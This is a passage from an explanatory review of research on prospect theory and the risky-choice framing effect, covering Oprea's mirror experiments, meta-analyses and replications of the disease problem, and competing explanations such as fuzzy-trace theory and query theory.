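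Campos-Mercade and colleagues also tested where the reference point lies, which prospect theory leaves open. In one experiment, 500 people decided how many lines of blurry Greek text to transcribe at different pay rates. Some rates were fixed, such as $0.20 a line, and others depended on a coin toss between a higher and a lower rate. Loss-averse people should work less for the uncertain rates, because each extra line widens the gap between the good result and the bad one. Everyone then chose how much to do when they had a 50% chance of earning $0.20 a line and a 50% chance of getting either $20 or nothing, however much they transcribed. In one condition, the overall chance was 45% for the $20 and 5% for nothing, and in the other these chances were reversed.

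If people measure outcomes from what they own now, that change should not affect their effort. If they measure from what they expect, loss-averse people should work harder when $20 is likely, so that being paid by the line feels less like a loss, and gain-seekers should work less. In this experiment and another on exchanging goods, people with a higher λ responded more strongly to expectations on average. Gain-seekers responded in the opposite direction in one experiment, but in the other they responded in the same direction as everyone else, only less strongly. The results favour expectations as a reference point, though not as the only influence on behaviour. They also show that a weak average effect can hide strong responses in opposite directions.

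### Prospect theory without risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, raised a more basic doubt, asking whether prospect theory's patterns require risk at all. He showed people sets of 100 boxes containing money and asked what each set was worth to them. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 were empty. In the lottery version, people received the contents of one random box, which gave them a 90% chance of $25. In the riskless version, which Oprea called a mirror, they received the average of all the boxes, a certain $22.50.

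A mirror involves no risk, so anyone who values a $22.50 mirror at less than that is giving up money, whatever their attitude to risk. Yet the 184 online participants in the main experiment undervalued mirrors with many $25 boxes and overvalued those with few, as they did with lotteries. With losses, they did the reverse. This fourfold pattern was 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries.

Apparent loss aversion also appeared in mirrors. If half the boxes hold a loss of $10 and half a gain of $12, the mirror pays a certain $1, so everyone should accept it. Many people required a larger gain, and by this measure loss aversion was about 80% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. People who showed the patterns more strongly in mirrors also tended to show them more strongly in lotteries (correlation 0.62). Among students playing for five times the stakes, the fourfold pattern was 82% as strong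 in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong.

Oprea concluded that much of the behavior researchers attribute to risk attitudes comes from the shortcuts people use when something is hard to value. If so, the same patterns could appear wherever an offer has several parts to add up, even without uncertainty. A forecaster would then have to consider how easily readers can see what an offer is worth. Simplifying the arithmetic may not remove the patterns, since using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference in Oprea's experiment.

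In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Oprea's data and attributed his results to confusing instructions. Three-quarters of the participants had made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn added that 21% of Oprea's participants had given at least one incoherent answer, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of the same amount, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

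Careless answers can produce the fourfold pattern by themselves. Someone who picks the middle of the scale, $12.50, for every gamble overvalues a 10% chance of $25 by $10 and undervalues a 90% chance of $25 by the same amount.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that the questions were meant to teach the rules, and that mistakes became rarer as people were corrected. Even among those who made no mistakes, the average valuation of mirrors differed from the correct value in the direction prospect theory predicts. About three-quarters of the valuation errors were in that direction. The correlation between mirrors and lotteries also remained in this group.

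The two sides' figures are compatible. The typical careful participant valued mirrors correctly, while those who erred mostly did so in the direction prospect theory predicts. The two sides disagree about how much this reveals about earlier research. Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, says that the behaviour his critics call measurement error is what he designed the mirrors to measure. Simonsohn replies that an unusually confusing experiment is a poor guide to how much error there is in simpler ones. The gap between 21% and 3% supports Simonsohn on this point.

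Careless answers cannot explain the majorities in the global replication, because people chose between two options and random picking pulls the result towards 50%. A systematic shortcut could still explain them. The evidence on simple choices conflicts. Oprea cites a follow-up by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose between mirrors much as they chose between lotteries. In a 2025 experiment by George Wu, one of Oprea's critics, people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when the options were lotteries, but not when they were mirrors.

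Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that mirrors can produce the patterns but thinks this supports prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky based the value function partly on how people perceive brightness and temperature, which involve no risk, and they never claimed that the resulting choices were rational. Oprea also says that the patterns are real and that his evidence concerns their cause. The dispute therefore gives little reason to expect the patterns to vanish from ordinary gambles, but it makes their strength harder to predict when the presentation changes.

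### Learning the odds instead of reading them

In all of these gambles, people read the probabilities, but outside the laboratory they often learn them by trying something repeatedly. Psychologists have found that people who learn this way tend to give rare outcomes less weight than people who read a description do, and sometimes less than the true probability warrants. One reason is that they may never see the rare outcome. A person who tries an option ten times has about a 60% chance of missing an outcome that occurs 5% of the time. Seidler's *Loss Aversion in Choices Versus Valuations from Experience* cites earlier work in which loss aversion also appears weaker in choices from experience.

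People still judge options by comparison when they learn from experience. In *Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries*, Anlló, Bavard and colleagues studied 561 people who learned the value of options by choosing among them. In all 11 countries, the value people gave an option depended on the context in which they had met it, which sometimes led them to worse choices. For example, the better of two poor options can come to seem more attractive than the worse of two good ones, even if it pays less. When the same people chose between matching lotteries with stated odds, their risk aversion differed significantly between countries.

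That difference between countries is consistent with the global replication. Ruggeri and colleagues also found that the share of people choosing each gamble varied between countries, even where the contrast between two questions went in the same direction in every country. A forecaster can therefore be more confident that the direction of a contrast will hold in another country than that the percentage choosing a particular option will.

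### Which components a forecaster can use

Prospect theory is most reliable when people read a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with fairly high stated odds, and the wording makes clear whether the outcomes are gains or losses. Most people will probably take a sure gain over a gamble, but gamble to avoid a sure loss. The 1979 percentages are too high to use as default estimates of how strong these preferences are, since most of the effects shrank when researchers measured them again.

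The weighting function is useful for unfamiliar risks that people know only from a stated probability. It is a poor guide to how regular customers choose, because they may have learned from experience how often a delivery is late or a discount appears. Even with stated odds, the predicted shift from seeking risk on very unlikely gains to avoiding it on very unlikely losses is less dependable than the opposite shift at higher odds.

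Loss aversion needs the most caution. A λ of about 2 is a reasonable starting point for bets with substantial stakes, but 1 is safer when the amounts are small, and any forecast should allow for a sizeable minority of people whose λ is below 1. The choice of λ affects forecasts for surcharges and for warnings about what people will lose by not acting, but it does not affect the disease problem.

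## How large and stable the disease-problem effect is

The two versions of the disease problem produced a 50-point difference in 1981. Researchers who have repeated the problem since have nearly always found a difference in the same direction, but in most large datasets it is 20 to 30 points. In one attempt during the COVID-19 pandemic, it was only about 5 points.

### Averages of published studies

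The first comprehensive meta-analysis (Kühberger, 1998) combined 230 effect sizes from about 30,000 people and found an average d of 0.31, or about 15 percentage points. It covered many kinds of risky choice, including money gambles and business decisions, and some of the experiments differed considerably from the disease problem. A year later, Kühberger and colleagues (1999), in *The effects of framing, reflection, probability, and payoff on risk preference*, analysed only problems built like the original. Across more than 40 studies, 63% of people took the sure option in the gain frame and 41% took it in the loss frame. That 22-point difference suggests the disease problem has a larger effect than the average framing task.

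In 2018, Steiger and Kühberger reanalysed the earlier research with a correction for publication bias. Such a correction normally lowers the average effect, but theirs raised it from 0.31 to 0.52. Kühberger infers that framing research has no publication bias.

This inference is too strong. Steiger and Kühberger used p-curve, which ignores non-significant results and estimates the true effect from how far the significant p-values fall below the 5% threshold. It works well when every experiment studies the same effect, but they found effects ranging from 0.16 to 0.91, depending on the features of the task.

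Suppose half of all experiments use a version of the problem with a true d of 0.60, and the other half use a version that has no effect. With 50 people per group, about 85% of the first half will reach significance, but only 2.5% of the second half will do so in the expected direction. The average true effect is 0.30 across all experiments and 0.58 across the significant ones. A method that uses only significant results will therefore estimate an effect near 0.58, whether journals published all the null results or none.

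The upward correction shows that many weak or null results were published, because the correction would have lowered the average if journals had published only significant results, though some null results may still be missing. Other framing research does show signs of bias. McDonald and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined 146 experiments on how positive or negative wording affects moral judgments and found an average d of 0.50, which fell when they corrected for publication bias.

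### The same question in many places

Replications avoid this problem if researchers plan them together and report every result. In the Many Labs project, reported in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues gave the disease problem and 11 other short studies to 36 samples of people, 25 of them in the United States. Twenty-seven samples took part in a laboratory and nine online. The researchers dropped the word "Asian" from the 1981 description of the disease and named each participant's own country.

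In the replication, which had 6,271 participants, the framing effect was d = 0.60, or about 29 percentage points. This is about half the original 1981 effect, which Klein and colleagues put at d = 1.13. Sampling error in 1981 is too small to account for the gap. Most likely, the original experiment became famous partly because its result was unusually strong, though the original students may also have differed from later participants.

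The effect was significant in 31 of the 36 samples and never significantly reversed. Roughly five non-significant results are what we would expect if the effect were the same everywhere, because most samples had only about 100 people, and a sample of that size would detect a d of 0.60 about 85% of the time. The results varied no more than expected by chance, and neither the country nor testing in a laboratory rather than online made a clear difference. However, true differences in d of around 0.1 between samples could have gone unnoticed.

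The much larger COVIDiSTRESS survey did find differences between countries. It recruited people through social media between March and May 2020 and included the disease problem in its questionnaire. Im and Chen (2022), in *To save or lose?*, analysed answers from 102,830 people in 49 countries and found the framing effect in every country, with an average h of 0.61. This measure compares two percentages and is similar in size to d. An h of 0.61 corresponds to about 65% choosing the sure option in one frame and 35% in the other.

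Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, used the same survey but excluded more respondents. They reported a d of 0.69 and concluded that the pandemic had made the effect larger than in Many Labs. But they calculated d from the odds of each choice, which gives higher values than the formula used for Many Labs. With the odds formula, the Many Labs result would be about 0.65, which shrinks the increase from 0.09 to about 0.04. The framing effect was slightly larger among people who were more worried about the coronavirus, by roughly 6% for one standard deviation more worry.

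Rachev and colleagues also found that the effect's size varied substantially between countries, but researchers disagree about what predicts this variation. Im and Chen found some evidence of smaller effects in more collectivist societies, where people put more weight on the group than on the individual. In *The Influence of Individualism-Collectivism on Risk Preference and Framing Effects*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) found the largest effects in countries that were neither strongly collectivist nor strongly individualist. A forecaster can expect the effect to appear in a new country, but cannot use culture to predict its size with much confidence.

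### Varying the problem itself

Many Labs and the COVIDiSTRESS survey tested different people on almost the same problem. Most other researchers have also kept the original 600 lives and one-third chance. Testing the same numbers thousands of times gives a precise estimate of the effect for those numbers, but it does not show how large the effect would be with a different problem.

In *Accelerating Psychological Science With Metastudies*, DeKay and colleagues (2022) sampled versions of the problem as well as people. In a metastudy, researchers list the features of an experiment that they could reasonably change, draw a large set of combinations of those features, and run each combination as a study with very few participants. Each study is too small to interpret alone, but together they give an average over many versions of the problem. They also show how much each feature matters, because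 the features vary independently. In an ordinary meta-analysis, experiments about money may tend to use different odds from experiments about lives, which makes it hard to tell whether the topic or the odds changed the result.

The first of the three metastudies varied these features:

- **Domain:** human lives, animals' lives, crops or money
- **Stakes:** for example, 600 human lives or $15,000, multiplied by factors from 0.1 to 10
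- **Probability:** 13 different values
- **Format of the probability:** a fraction, a percentage or words
- **Expected value:** equal for the two options, or better for one of them
- **Risk:** a sure option against a gamble, or a slightly risky option against a riskier one
- **Presentation:** the order of the options and their layout on the page

These features combine in thousands of ways, and the framing effect held up well across nearly all of them. It averaged about 26 percentage points, though it was smaller at extreme probabilities. This is better evidence that the effect does not depend on the details of the original problem than any number of exact repetitions would be.

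Contrary to the theories, the effect was up to twice as large when a slightly risky option replaced the sure one. Prospect theory, the leading explanation, predicts a smaller effect because the two options then differ less in risk. The average effect therefore generalized to new versions of the problem better than prospect theory did.

The estimates are closer together in percentage points than their different units suggest:

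| Evidence | What it covers | Reported effect | Difference between frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, 1981 | 307 students | d = 1.13 | 50 points |
| Kühberger, 1998 | Many kinds of risky choice | d = 0.31 | about 15 points |
| Kühberger and colleagues, 1999 | Problems like the original | 63% and 41% choosing the sure option | 22 points |
| Steiger and Kühberger, 2018 | Many kinds of risky choice, significant results only | d = 0.52 | about 25 points |
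| Klein and colleagues, 2014 | The original problem, 36 samples | d = 0.60 | about 29 points |
| Im and Chen, 2022 | A close variant, 49 countries | h = 0.61 | about 30 points |
| DeKay and colleagues, 2022 | Many versions of the problem | – | about 26 points |

Much of the remaining spread probably comes from differences in the tasks each estimate covers. Among figures published after 1981, the studies closest to the original problem give the highest, and the average across the widest mix of tasks is the lowest. For a new problem with a stated sure option and a gamble, a reasonable starting forecast is therefore nearer 25 points than 50, and lower if the problem looks very different from the original.

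In all of these studies, people read a summary of the possible outcomes. Three teams instead let people learn the outcomes by repeatedly pressing buttons or turning over cards to reveal possible results, such as "200 people saved". Two found a weaker framing effect, and the third found a reversed one. Kühberger (2021), in *Risky choice framing by experience*, objects that this procedure treats a single epidemic as if it happened many times. An alternative is to show the fate of one person at a time, but then the sure option and the gamble would look identical, since each person has a one-in-three chance of survival under both. The disease problem may have no exact equivalent for people who learn from experience.

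### A test during a real epidemic

*Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) gave 1,000 Americans a more realistic version of the problem in September and October 2020. They imagined being in charge of pandemic policy for their state, where ending all remaining restrictions would boost the economy but cause 600 deaths a week. In the gain frame, one way of loosening the rules more slowly would save "200 of those 600 people", and another had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. The loss frame described the same options in terms of deaths, and a third version mentioned both deaths and people saved.

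The sure option was only about 5 percentage points more popular in the gain frame than in the loss frame, and the difference was not statistically significant. With about 330 people per version, the margin of error is roughly 8 points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a result so far below the usual 20 to 30 points.

In the same survey, the framing effect appeared larger among people more closely affected by the pandemic. The difference between frames was about 20 points among respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID-19, compared with about 6 points among those who did not. It was about 14 points among people who reported losing sleep over the pandemic, and slightly reversed among those who did not. These subgroups were small and the differences between frames were not significant, but the results give no sign that closer involvement protects people from framing.

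Other pandemic studies also found the usual effect. Gaines compared the result with 11 estimates from six articles that repeated the disease problem in 2020. None was as large as the 1981 effect, but most were at least as large as the Many Labs effect. It made little difference whether the question was about COVID-19 or an unnamed disease. Otterbring and colleagues (2021) replicated the effect with both real and hypothetical diseases.

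The cause may therefore be some detail of the new version. The phrase "200 of those 600 people" makes it easier to notice that 400 others will die, which could weaken the gain frame. But results differed more from those of 1981 in the loss frame, which did not contain that phrase. The new version also set deaths against economic recovery, on an issue Americans had been arguing about for months, so some respondents may have relied on opinions they already held.

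Whatever the cause, the new version kept the original numbers and odds and still described the outcomes as lives saved or deaths. Prospect theory's formulas use only these features, so they would have predicted the same effect as before. The choice was also still hypothetical, since nobody's answer changed a state's policy, so the experiment doesn't show how officials or voters would respond to such frames when a decision had real consequences.

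### Two standards of success

Most of these studies count the effect as replicated if significantly more people choose the sure option in the gain frame than in the loss frame. Kühberger contrasts this with a stricter standard, which requires that most people choose the sure option in the gain frame and that most choose the gamble in the loss frame.

He gives the example of an experiment with 30 people in each frame, in which ten choose the sure option in the gain frame and three choose it in the loss frame. The difference between 33% and 10% is significant (p = 0.029), so the experiment meets the first standard. It fails the second because most people gamble in both frames, including two-thirds of those in the gain frame.

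The d in this example is about 0.59, almost the same as in Many Labs. An effect size alone therefore cannot show whether changing the frame will change the majority's choice, because that also depends on how popular the sure option is to begin with.

Real experiments differ in the same way. *Online panels in social science research* reports four online samples that meet both standards in their raw percentages. Between 64% and 74% chose the sure option in the gain frame, and between 57% and 63% gambled in the loss frame. In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) gave US adults four problems about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the standard wording, participants chose the gamble 24% of the time in the gain frame and 48% in the loss frame. That is a difference of about 24 points, but they still chose the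 sure option slightly more often than the gamble in the loss frame.

The stricter standard is closer to what prospect theory predicts, but its dividing line of 50% needs a justification. It makes sense if people would split evenly without a frame, which expected utility does not require. Kühberger cites an experiment by Druckman as tentative support for an even split. In that experiment, the framing effect disappeared when the sure option mentioned both the 200 people saved and the 400 who would die. But in DeKay's experiment, people who read complete descriptions of both options gambled only 25% of the time in the gain frame and 35% in the loss frame, so most choices favoured the sure option in both frames.

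The first standard is enough for a writer who wants to know whether wording changes choices. To predict which option most people will choose, the writer also needs an estimate of what they would prefer under a neutral description. If half would take the sure option, a 25-point framing effect might produce 62% in one frame and 38% in the other, which changes the majority choice. If 65% would take it, the same effect might produce 77% and 52%, and most people would choose the sure option in both frames.

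## Experiments on what makes the effect grow, shrink or reverse

The classic disease problem always states both possible results of the gamble, but only half the result of the sure programme. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400 people, and "400 people will die" leaves out the 200 survivors. Readers can work out the missing half by subtracting from the total given in the cover story. But experimenters can enlarge, remove or reverse the framing effect just by changing which halves they state, which suggests that many readers don't use the missing half.

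### Leaving out half of the gamble

Kühberger and Tanner (2010) shortened the gamble in two ways. One version kept only the "all" outcome, which was a one-third chance that all are saved or a two-thirds chance that all die, depending on the wording. The other kept only the "nobody" outcome, a two-thirds chance that nobody is saved or a one-third chance that nobody dies. Their 558 participants came from the United States and Europe. Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,119 people in China, using the same four environmental problems, including polluted drinking water and a fish disease.

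| Stated part of the gamble | Chose the gamble, 2010 (gain / loss) | Difference | Chose the gamble, China (gain / loss) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both results | 30% / 61% | 31 points | 44% / 65% | 21 points |
| Only the "everyone" result | 52% / 48% | −4 points | 57% / 54% | −4 points |
| Only the "nobody" result | 23% / 78% | 55 points | 31% / 76% | 46 points |

Deleting the words about nobody removed the framing effect, and keeping only those words roughly doubled it.

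Prospect theory's formulas cannot produce this pattern. They give the "nobody" result a value of zero, so deleting it should not have removed the effect. The theory can explain the larger effect in the bottom row if readers take the wording literally, because a gamble that offers only a chance of saving nobody is worth nothing. If readers fill in the missing half of the gamble, the theory predicts the ordinary framing effect in all three rows.

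Fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, explains all three rows. According to the theory, people keep in mind both the exact figures and a much simpler version of their meaning, called the gist, and decide using the simplest gist that separates the options. In the gain frame, the sure option becomes "some people are saved" and the gamble becomes "some people are saved, or nobody is". The only difference is the possibility that nobody is saved, which makes the sure option look better. In the loss frame, the sure option becomes "some people die" and the gamble becomes "some people die, or nobody does", so the possibility that nobody dies makes the gamble look better.

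If the gamble's "nobody" result is left out, both options reduce to "some people are saved" in one wording and "some people die" in the other. People then have to compare the exact figures, which are equal on average, so they have no clear preference. If only the "nobody" result is left in, people can compare only "some" with "nobody", and the effect grows.

One of Zhou and colleagues' follow-up experiments, which varied the figures, also fits the idea that people rely on gist. On average, the gamble saved 20% fewer children than the sure option, the same number, or 20% more. With the classic wording in the gain frame, 44%, 49% and 50% of people chose the gamble, respectively, and the expected number of children saved had no significant effect on choices across the experiment. Changing the figures by that much apparently affected choices less than changing which results the text mentioned.

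### Scoring the stated halves

The sure option can also list the people saved, the people not saved, or both. Under prospect theory, expanding "200 people will be saved" to "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved" should again make no difference. If the reader's reference point is all 600 people dying, the 400 who are not saved are neither a gain nor a loss. A reader might count them as losses instead, but the theory has no rule for when that happens.

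Tombu and Mandel proposed a different explanation in 2015, the explicated valence account. Under this account, people compare options by the valence (good or bad) of the outcomes the text states. In the classic gain frame, the text states only a good outcome for the sure option but a good and a bad one for the gamble, so people prefer the sure option. In the loss frame, the text states only a bad outcome for the sure option, so the gamble, which still has both, looks better. If the text states a good and a bad outcome for each option, neither has an advantage.

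DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, turned this idea into a score. An option scores +1 if it states only its good half, −1 if it states only its bad half, and 0 if it states both. The prediction then takes two steps:

gamble's advantage = gamble's score − sure option's score

predicted framing effect = (advantage in the loss frame − advantage in the gain frame) / 2

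For the classic wording, the gamble's advantage is 0 − 1 = −1 in the gain frame and 0 − (−1) = +1 in the loss frame. The predicted effect is (1 − (−1)) / 2 = 1, which is the unit for the other predicted effects. This pairing is mismatched because the wording includes only the good half of the sure option in the gain frame and only the bad half in the loss frame. In a matched pairing, the same halves appear in both frames. For example, when both options are described in full, the gamble's advantage is 0 in each frame, and the predicted effect is (0 − 0) / 2 = 0.

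A description can give the good half of each option, the bad half or both, which makes nine possible descriptions in each frame. Pairing every gain description with every loss description gives 81 combinations. DeKay and Dou tested them all with 906 people online and 521 students. The scores predicted much of the variation in people's choices but did not explain all of the framing effect.

DeKay then repeated the experiment with 1,697 US adults, chosen to resemble the adult population on most characteristics, though people with less education were underrepresented. Each person saw one of the 18 descriptions, applied to all four problems. DeKay also randomized which option came first, because the sure option had always come first in 2024. The table shows some of the pairings with the numbers from the disease problem, but the real problems used other numbers, such as 3,000 people at risk from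 a disease.

| Pairing | Gain frame | Loss frame | Predicted effect | Chose the gamble (gain / loss) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | 200 saved, or a gamble with both results | 400 die, or a gamble with both results | 1 | 24% / 48% | 24 points |
| Both options complete | 200 saved and 400 not saved, or a gamble with both results | 200 do not die and 400 die, or a gamble with both results | 0 | 25% / 35% | 10 points |
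| No "nobody" result | 200 saved, or a 1/3 chance that 600 are saved | 400 die, or a 2/3 chance that 600 die | 0 | 37% / 30% | −7 points |
| Enlarged | 200 saved, or a 2/3 chance that none are saved | 400 die, or a 1/3 chance that none die | 2 | 11% / 82% | 71 points |
| Reversed | 400 not saved, or a 1/3 chance that 600 are saved | 200 do not die, or a 2/3 chance that 600 die | −2 | 62% / 21% | −41 points |

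The gain wording in the bottom row is still about saving people, but most readers gambled because the sure option was described only by a bad outcome and the gamble only by a good one. Across the nine descriptions, the share choosing the gamble ranged from 11% to 62% within the gain frame and from 21% to 82% within the loss frame. Both ranges are at least twice as wide as the classic framing effect. To predict how people will choose, a writer therefore needs to look at which outcomes are given for each option, as well as whether the text is about gains or losses.

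### What remains when both options are complete

Both the explicated valence account, as Tombu and Mandel proposed it, and fuzzy-trace theory predict no framing effect when the descriptions are complete. In DeKay's replication, however, slightly less than half of the classic effect remained. It was significant in three of the four problems, and regardless of which option came first. DeKay and Dou had found the same thing in 2024, but with only 97 people reading complete descriptions, compared with 477 in the replication.

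The estimate that slightly less than half of the effect remains is rough, because only 118 people in the replication saw the classic wording. The 24-point effect therefore has a margin of error of at least 8 points either way. But a framing effect also appeared when other matched descriptions left out the same halves in both frames. Across the nine matched pairings, the loss frame increased gambling by 2 to 20 points, and the difference was significant in seven.

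These results conflict with earlier experiments, in which complete descriptions typically removed the effect. DeKay cites eight earlier works, including the metastudy of many versions of the problem. Chance may explain much of the disagreement, because most of the earlier studies gave complete descriptions to fewer than 100 people. An experiment with 50 people in each frame, each making one choice, would detect a true difference of 10 percentage points only about one time in five, so a run of null results would be unsurprising.

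Pooling the earlier studies should reduce this problem. In *Is the Risky-Choice Framing Effect an Artifact of Mismatched Options?*, Dou and DeKay (2019) reanalysed the comparisons from a review of fuzzy-trace research and found only a small, non-significant framing effect after accounting for gist. But that review covered only seven of the 81 possible pairings. Most of the earlier studies with complete descriptions also took place outside the United States, and one showed participants videos of balls rolling down tracks. The new experiments are better evidence for American adults who read a written problem, though complete descriptions might still remove the effect in other settings.

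DeKay suggests that the original scoring misses the part of the effect that remains because it gives "400 people will not be saved" and "no people will be saved" the same score, although the second is intuitively worse. A revised version of the explicated valence account uses a number f, with a best-fitting value of 0.61, to make the scores of phrases such as "will not be saved" less extreme in the sure option. A complete sure option then scores 1 − f = +0.39 in the gain frame and −0.39 in the loss frame, instead of 0 in both. The complete gamble still scores 0, so its advantage over the sure option is −0.39 in the gain frame and +0.39 in the loss frame. The predicted framing effect is (0.39 − (−0.39)) / 2 = 0.39, or 39% of the classic effect, compared with about 42% observed.

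That agreement is only limited support for the account, because DeKay estimated f from the same choices and had not registered this version of the account before the experiment. The same value of f also fitted the two samples from 2024, which is stronger support. But the revised account predicts the same effect for every matched pairing, and it is not yet clear whether chance alone explains the range from 2 to 20 points. For someone choosing between two wordings, it is safer to assume that complete descriptions reduce framing effects than that they eliminate them.

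Incomplete descriptions may also affect choices because readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. In its simplest form, this explanation makes the same predictions as DeKay and Dou's scores for all 18 descriptions, so the choices alone cannot show which account is right.

### Very likely and very unlikely outcomes

Fuzzy-trace theory predicts choices better than prospect theory when part of the text is missing, but it has trouble with extreme probabilities. A gamble with a 1% chance of success and one with a 50% chance have the same gist, "some people are saved, or nobody is". The theory therefore predicts about the same framing effect at every probability, unless people round 1% down to zero and 99% up to certainty. Prospect theory predicts that the effect shrinks towards the extremes.

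DeKay and Garge (2023), in *Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect*, tested how the framing effect varies with probability in 807 people online, then combined the results with earlier data for a total of 2,518. The effect followed an inverted U, largest at moderate probabilities and smaller at extreme ones such as 1% and 99%. Prospect theory predicts this shape, but the effect was still sizeable at the extremes, where the calculation with the 1992 parameters gives none. Some of this remaining effect could arise because people differ in their parameters or round extreme probabilities in only one frame.

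DeKay and Garge compared five theories on seven features of the results, and none explained all seven. Prospect theory came a close second to the transfer-of-attention-exchange theory, another mathematical model, in which the weight of an outcome depends partly on how it ranks among the others. Both did slightly better than fuzzy-trace theory, with or without rounding. Prospect theory is therefore the better guide when a writer plans to change the odds, but fuzzy-trace theory and the explicated valence account are better guides when the writer plans to delete or add half of an option.

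Moderate changes in the odds may not change the framing effect much. Zhou and colleagues used the classic wording with 25%, 47% and 72% chances of success and found framing effects of about 30, 27 and 19 points, which did not differ significantly.

### Numbers or percentages

Prospect theory's value function also seems to depend on the units used to describe outcomes. In *When Payoffs Look Like Probabilities*, Müller-Trede, Sher and McKenzie (2018) gave 974 people online a version of the disease problem in which a natural disaster threatens a village of 600. Some read the outcomes as numbers of inhabitants, as in the original problem. Others read that 33% would be saved or that 67% would die, with gambles that might save or kill 100%.

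When the options used numbers, 69% of people chose the sure option in the gain frame and 37% did in the loss frame. When they used percentages, the figures were 65% and 52%. Percentages reduced the framing effect from about 33 points to 14, mostly because people gambled less in the loss frame.

The researchers attribute this result to the visible upper limit of a percentage. The difference between 400 and 600 deaths seems modest because the usual value function is flat at large numbers, so people are willing to risk the extra 200. But people are sensitive to changes near 100%, just as they are when a probability approaches certainty, so the step from 67% to 100% feels bigger. A percentage also makes the unstated outcome easier to work out, since anyone who reads that 67% will die can quickly tell that 33% will live. The experiment does not rule out that this contributed, but if it did, it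 is surprising that the gain frame changed so little.

Müller-Trede and colleagues found a related effect in choices that involved no losses. They asked 145 students to choose between a 25% chance of winning $2,170 and a 20% chance of winning $2,976, both from a pot of $3,100. When the prizes were shown in dollars, 51% chose the safer gamble. When the same prizes were shown as 70% and 96% of the pot, 25% did. A forecast based on experiments with dollar amounts or numbers of lives may therefore be wrong for a text that uses percentages, even if everything else is the same.

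### Which reasons come to mind first

Query theory, which psychologists introduced in 2007, concerns what people think about while choosing, whereas the theories above concern how people represent the options. It proposes that people search their memory for answers to one question at a time, such as why they should take the sure option and then why they should gamble. The earlier question tends to bring up more reasons, which make it harder to recall answers to the later one. A frame can therefore change a choice by changing which question people start with. In the disease problem, "saved" might lead people to think first about the benefits of a certain rescue, while "die" might lead them to think first about ways to avoid certain deaths.

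Researchers test query theory by asking people to list their thoughts as they decide, or by telling them which thoughts to list first. Composto, Duncan and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects*, combined results from 27 papers. Across 11,202 people, the frame changed the order of thoughts by d = 0.34. Manipulating that order lowered the frame's effect on choice from d = 0.92 (samples totalling 1,680 people) to d = 0.39 (samples totalling 1,720). For choices split fairly evenly between two options, that would be a fall from about 42 percentage points to 19.

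Both 0.92 and 0.39 measure the effect of the frame, not of the order of thoughts. The 27 papers also cover choices between sooner and later rewards and between products with several features, so 0.92 is not a new estimate for the disease problem. The drop from 0.92 to 0.39 is good evidence that the order of thoughts matters, because the researchers controlled that order. It is weaker evidence about how much of an ordinary framing effect comes from thought order, since telling people to start with the reasons for one option may also hint that it deserves more attention. Composto and colleagues found that thought order and content explained only part of the frame's effect.

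Query theory is compatible with the other explanations. A text that mentions only survivors may well bring reasons for the sure option to mind first, so the outcomes a text states and the order of readers' thoughts could be two steps in the same process. The theory is harder to use for forecasting because a writer can count the good and bad outcomes in a sentence, but would have to ask a sample of readers what they thought of first. It also suggests that having people consider the neglected option first could reduce the framing effect without changing the text.

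### Accountants, students and reflective thinkers

If framing effects came from poor arithmetic or hasty thinking, people who are good with numbers should show small ones. Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased* with 259 certified public accountants and 648 students in the United States. The accountants had practised for 11 years on average. Everyone answered two problems, one in the gain frame and one in the loss frame. One problem was about a disease and the other about business, to make the connection less noticeable. The instructions said that all the numbers were exact.

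Students gambled 30% of the time in the gain frame and 65% in the loss frame. Accountants gambled more often, at 42% and 78%, but the framing effect was about 35 points in both groups. Business problems produced slightly smaller effects than disease problems, but this was equally true of students and accountants, so professional experience did not make accountants less susceptible to framing on familiar material.

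The participants also took the cognitive reflection test, which has three puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. According to dual-process theories, which contrast fast intuition with slow deliberation, people who resist the tempting answers should also resist framing.

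| Correct answers | Framing effect, students | Framing effect, accountants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 points | 33 points |
| 1 | 38 points | 30 points |
| 2 | 36 points | 56 points |
| 3 | 44 points | 25 points |

Students who did better on the test had larger framing effects. The accountants' results went up and down without a clear trend, but each figure comes from only about 45 to 80 people, so some of the variation is probably chance. The effect was significant at every score in both groups.

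Reyna and colleagues see this as support for fuzzy-trace theory, in which experts can calculate well but still choose by gist. The results count against the idea that framing is mainly a failure of arithmetic or reflection. They are weaker evidence for fuzzy-trace theory over prospect theory, because prospect theory does not imply that numerate people are immune to framing.

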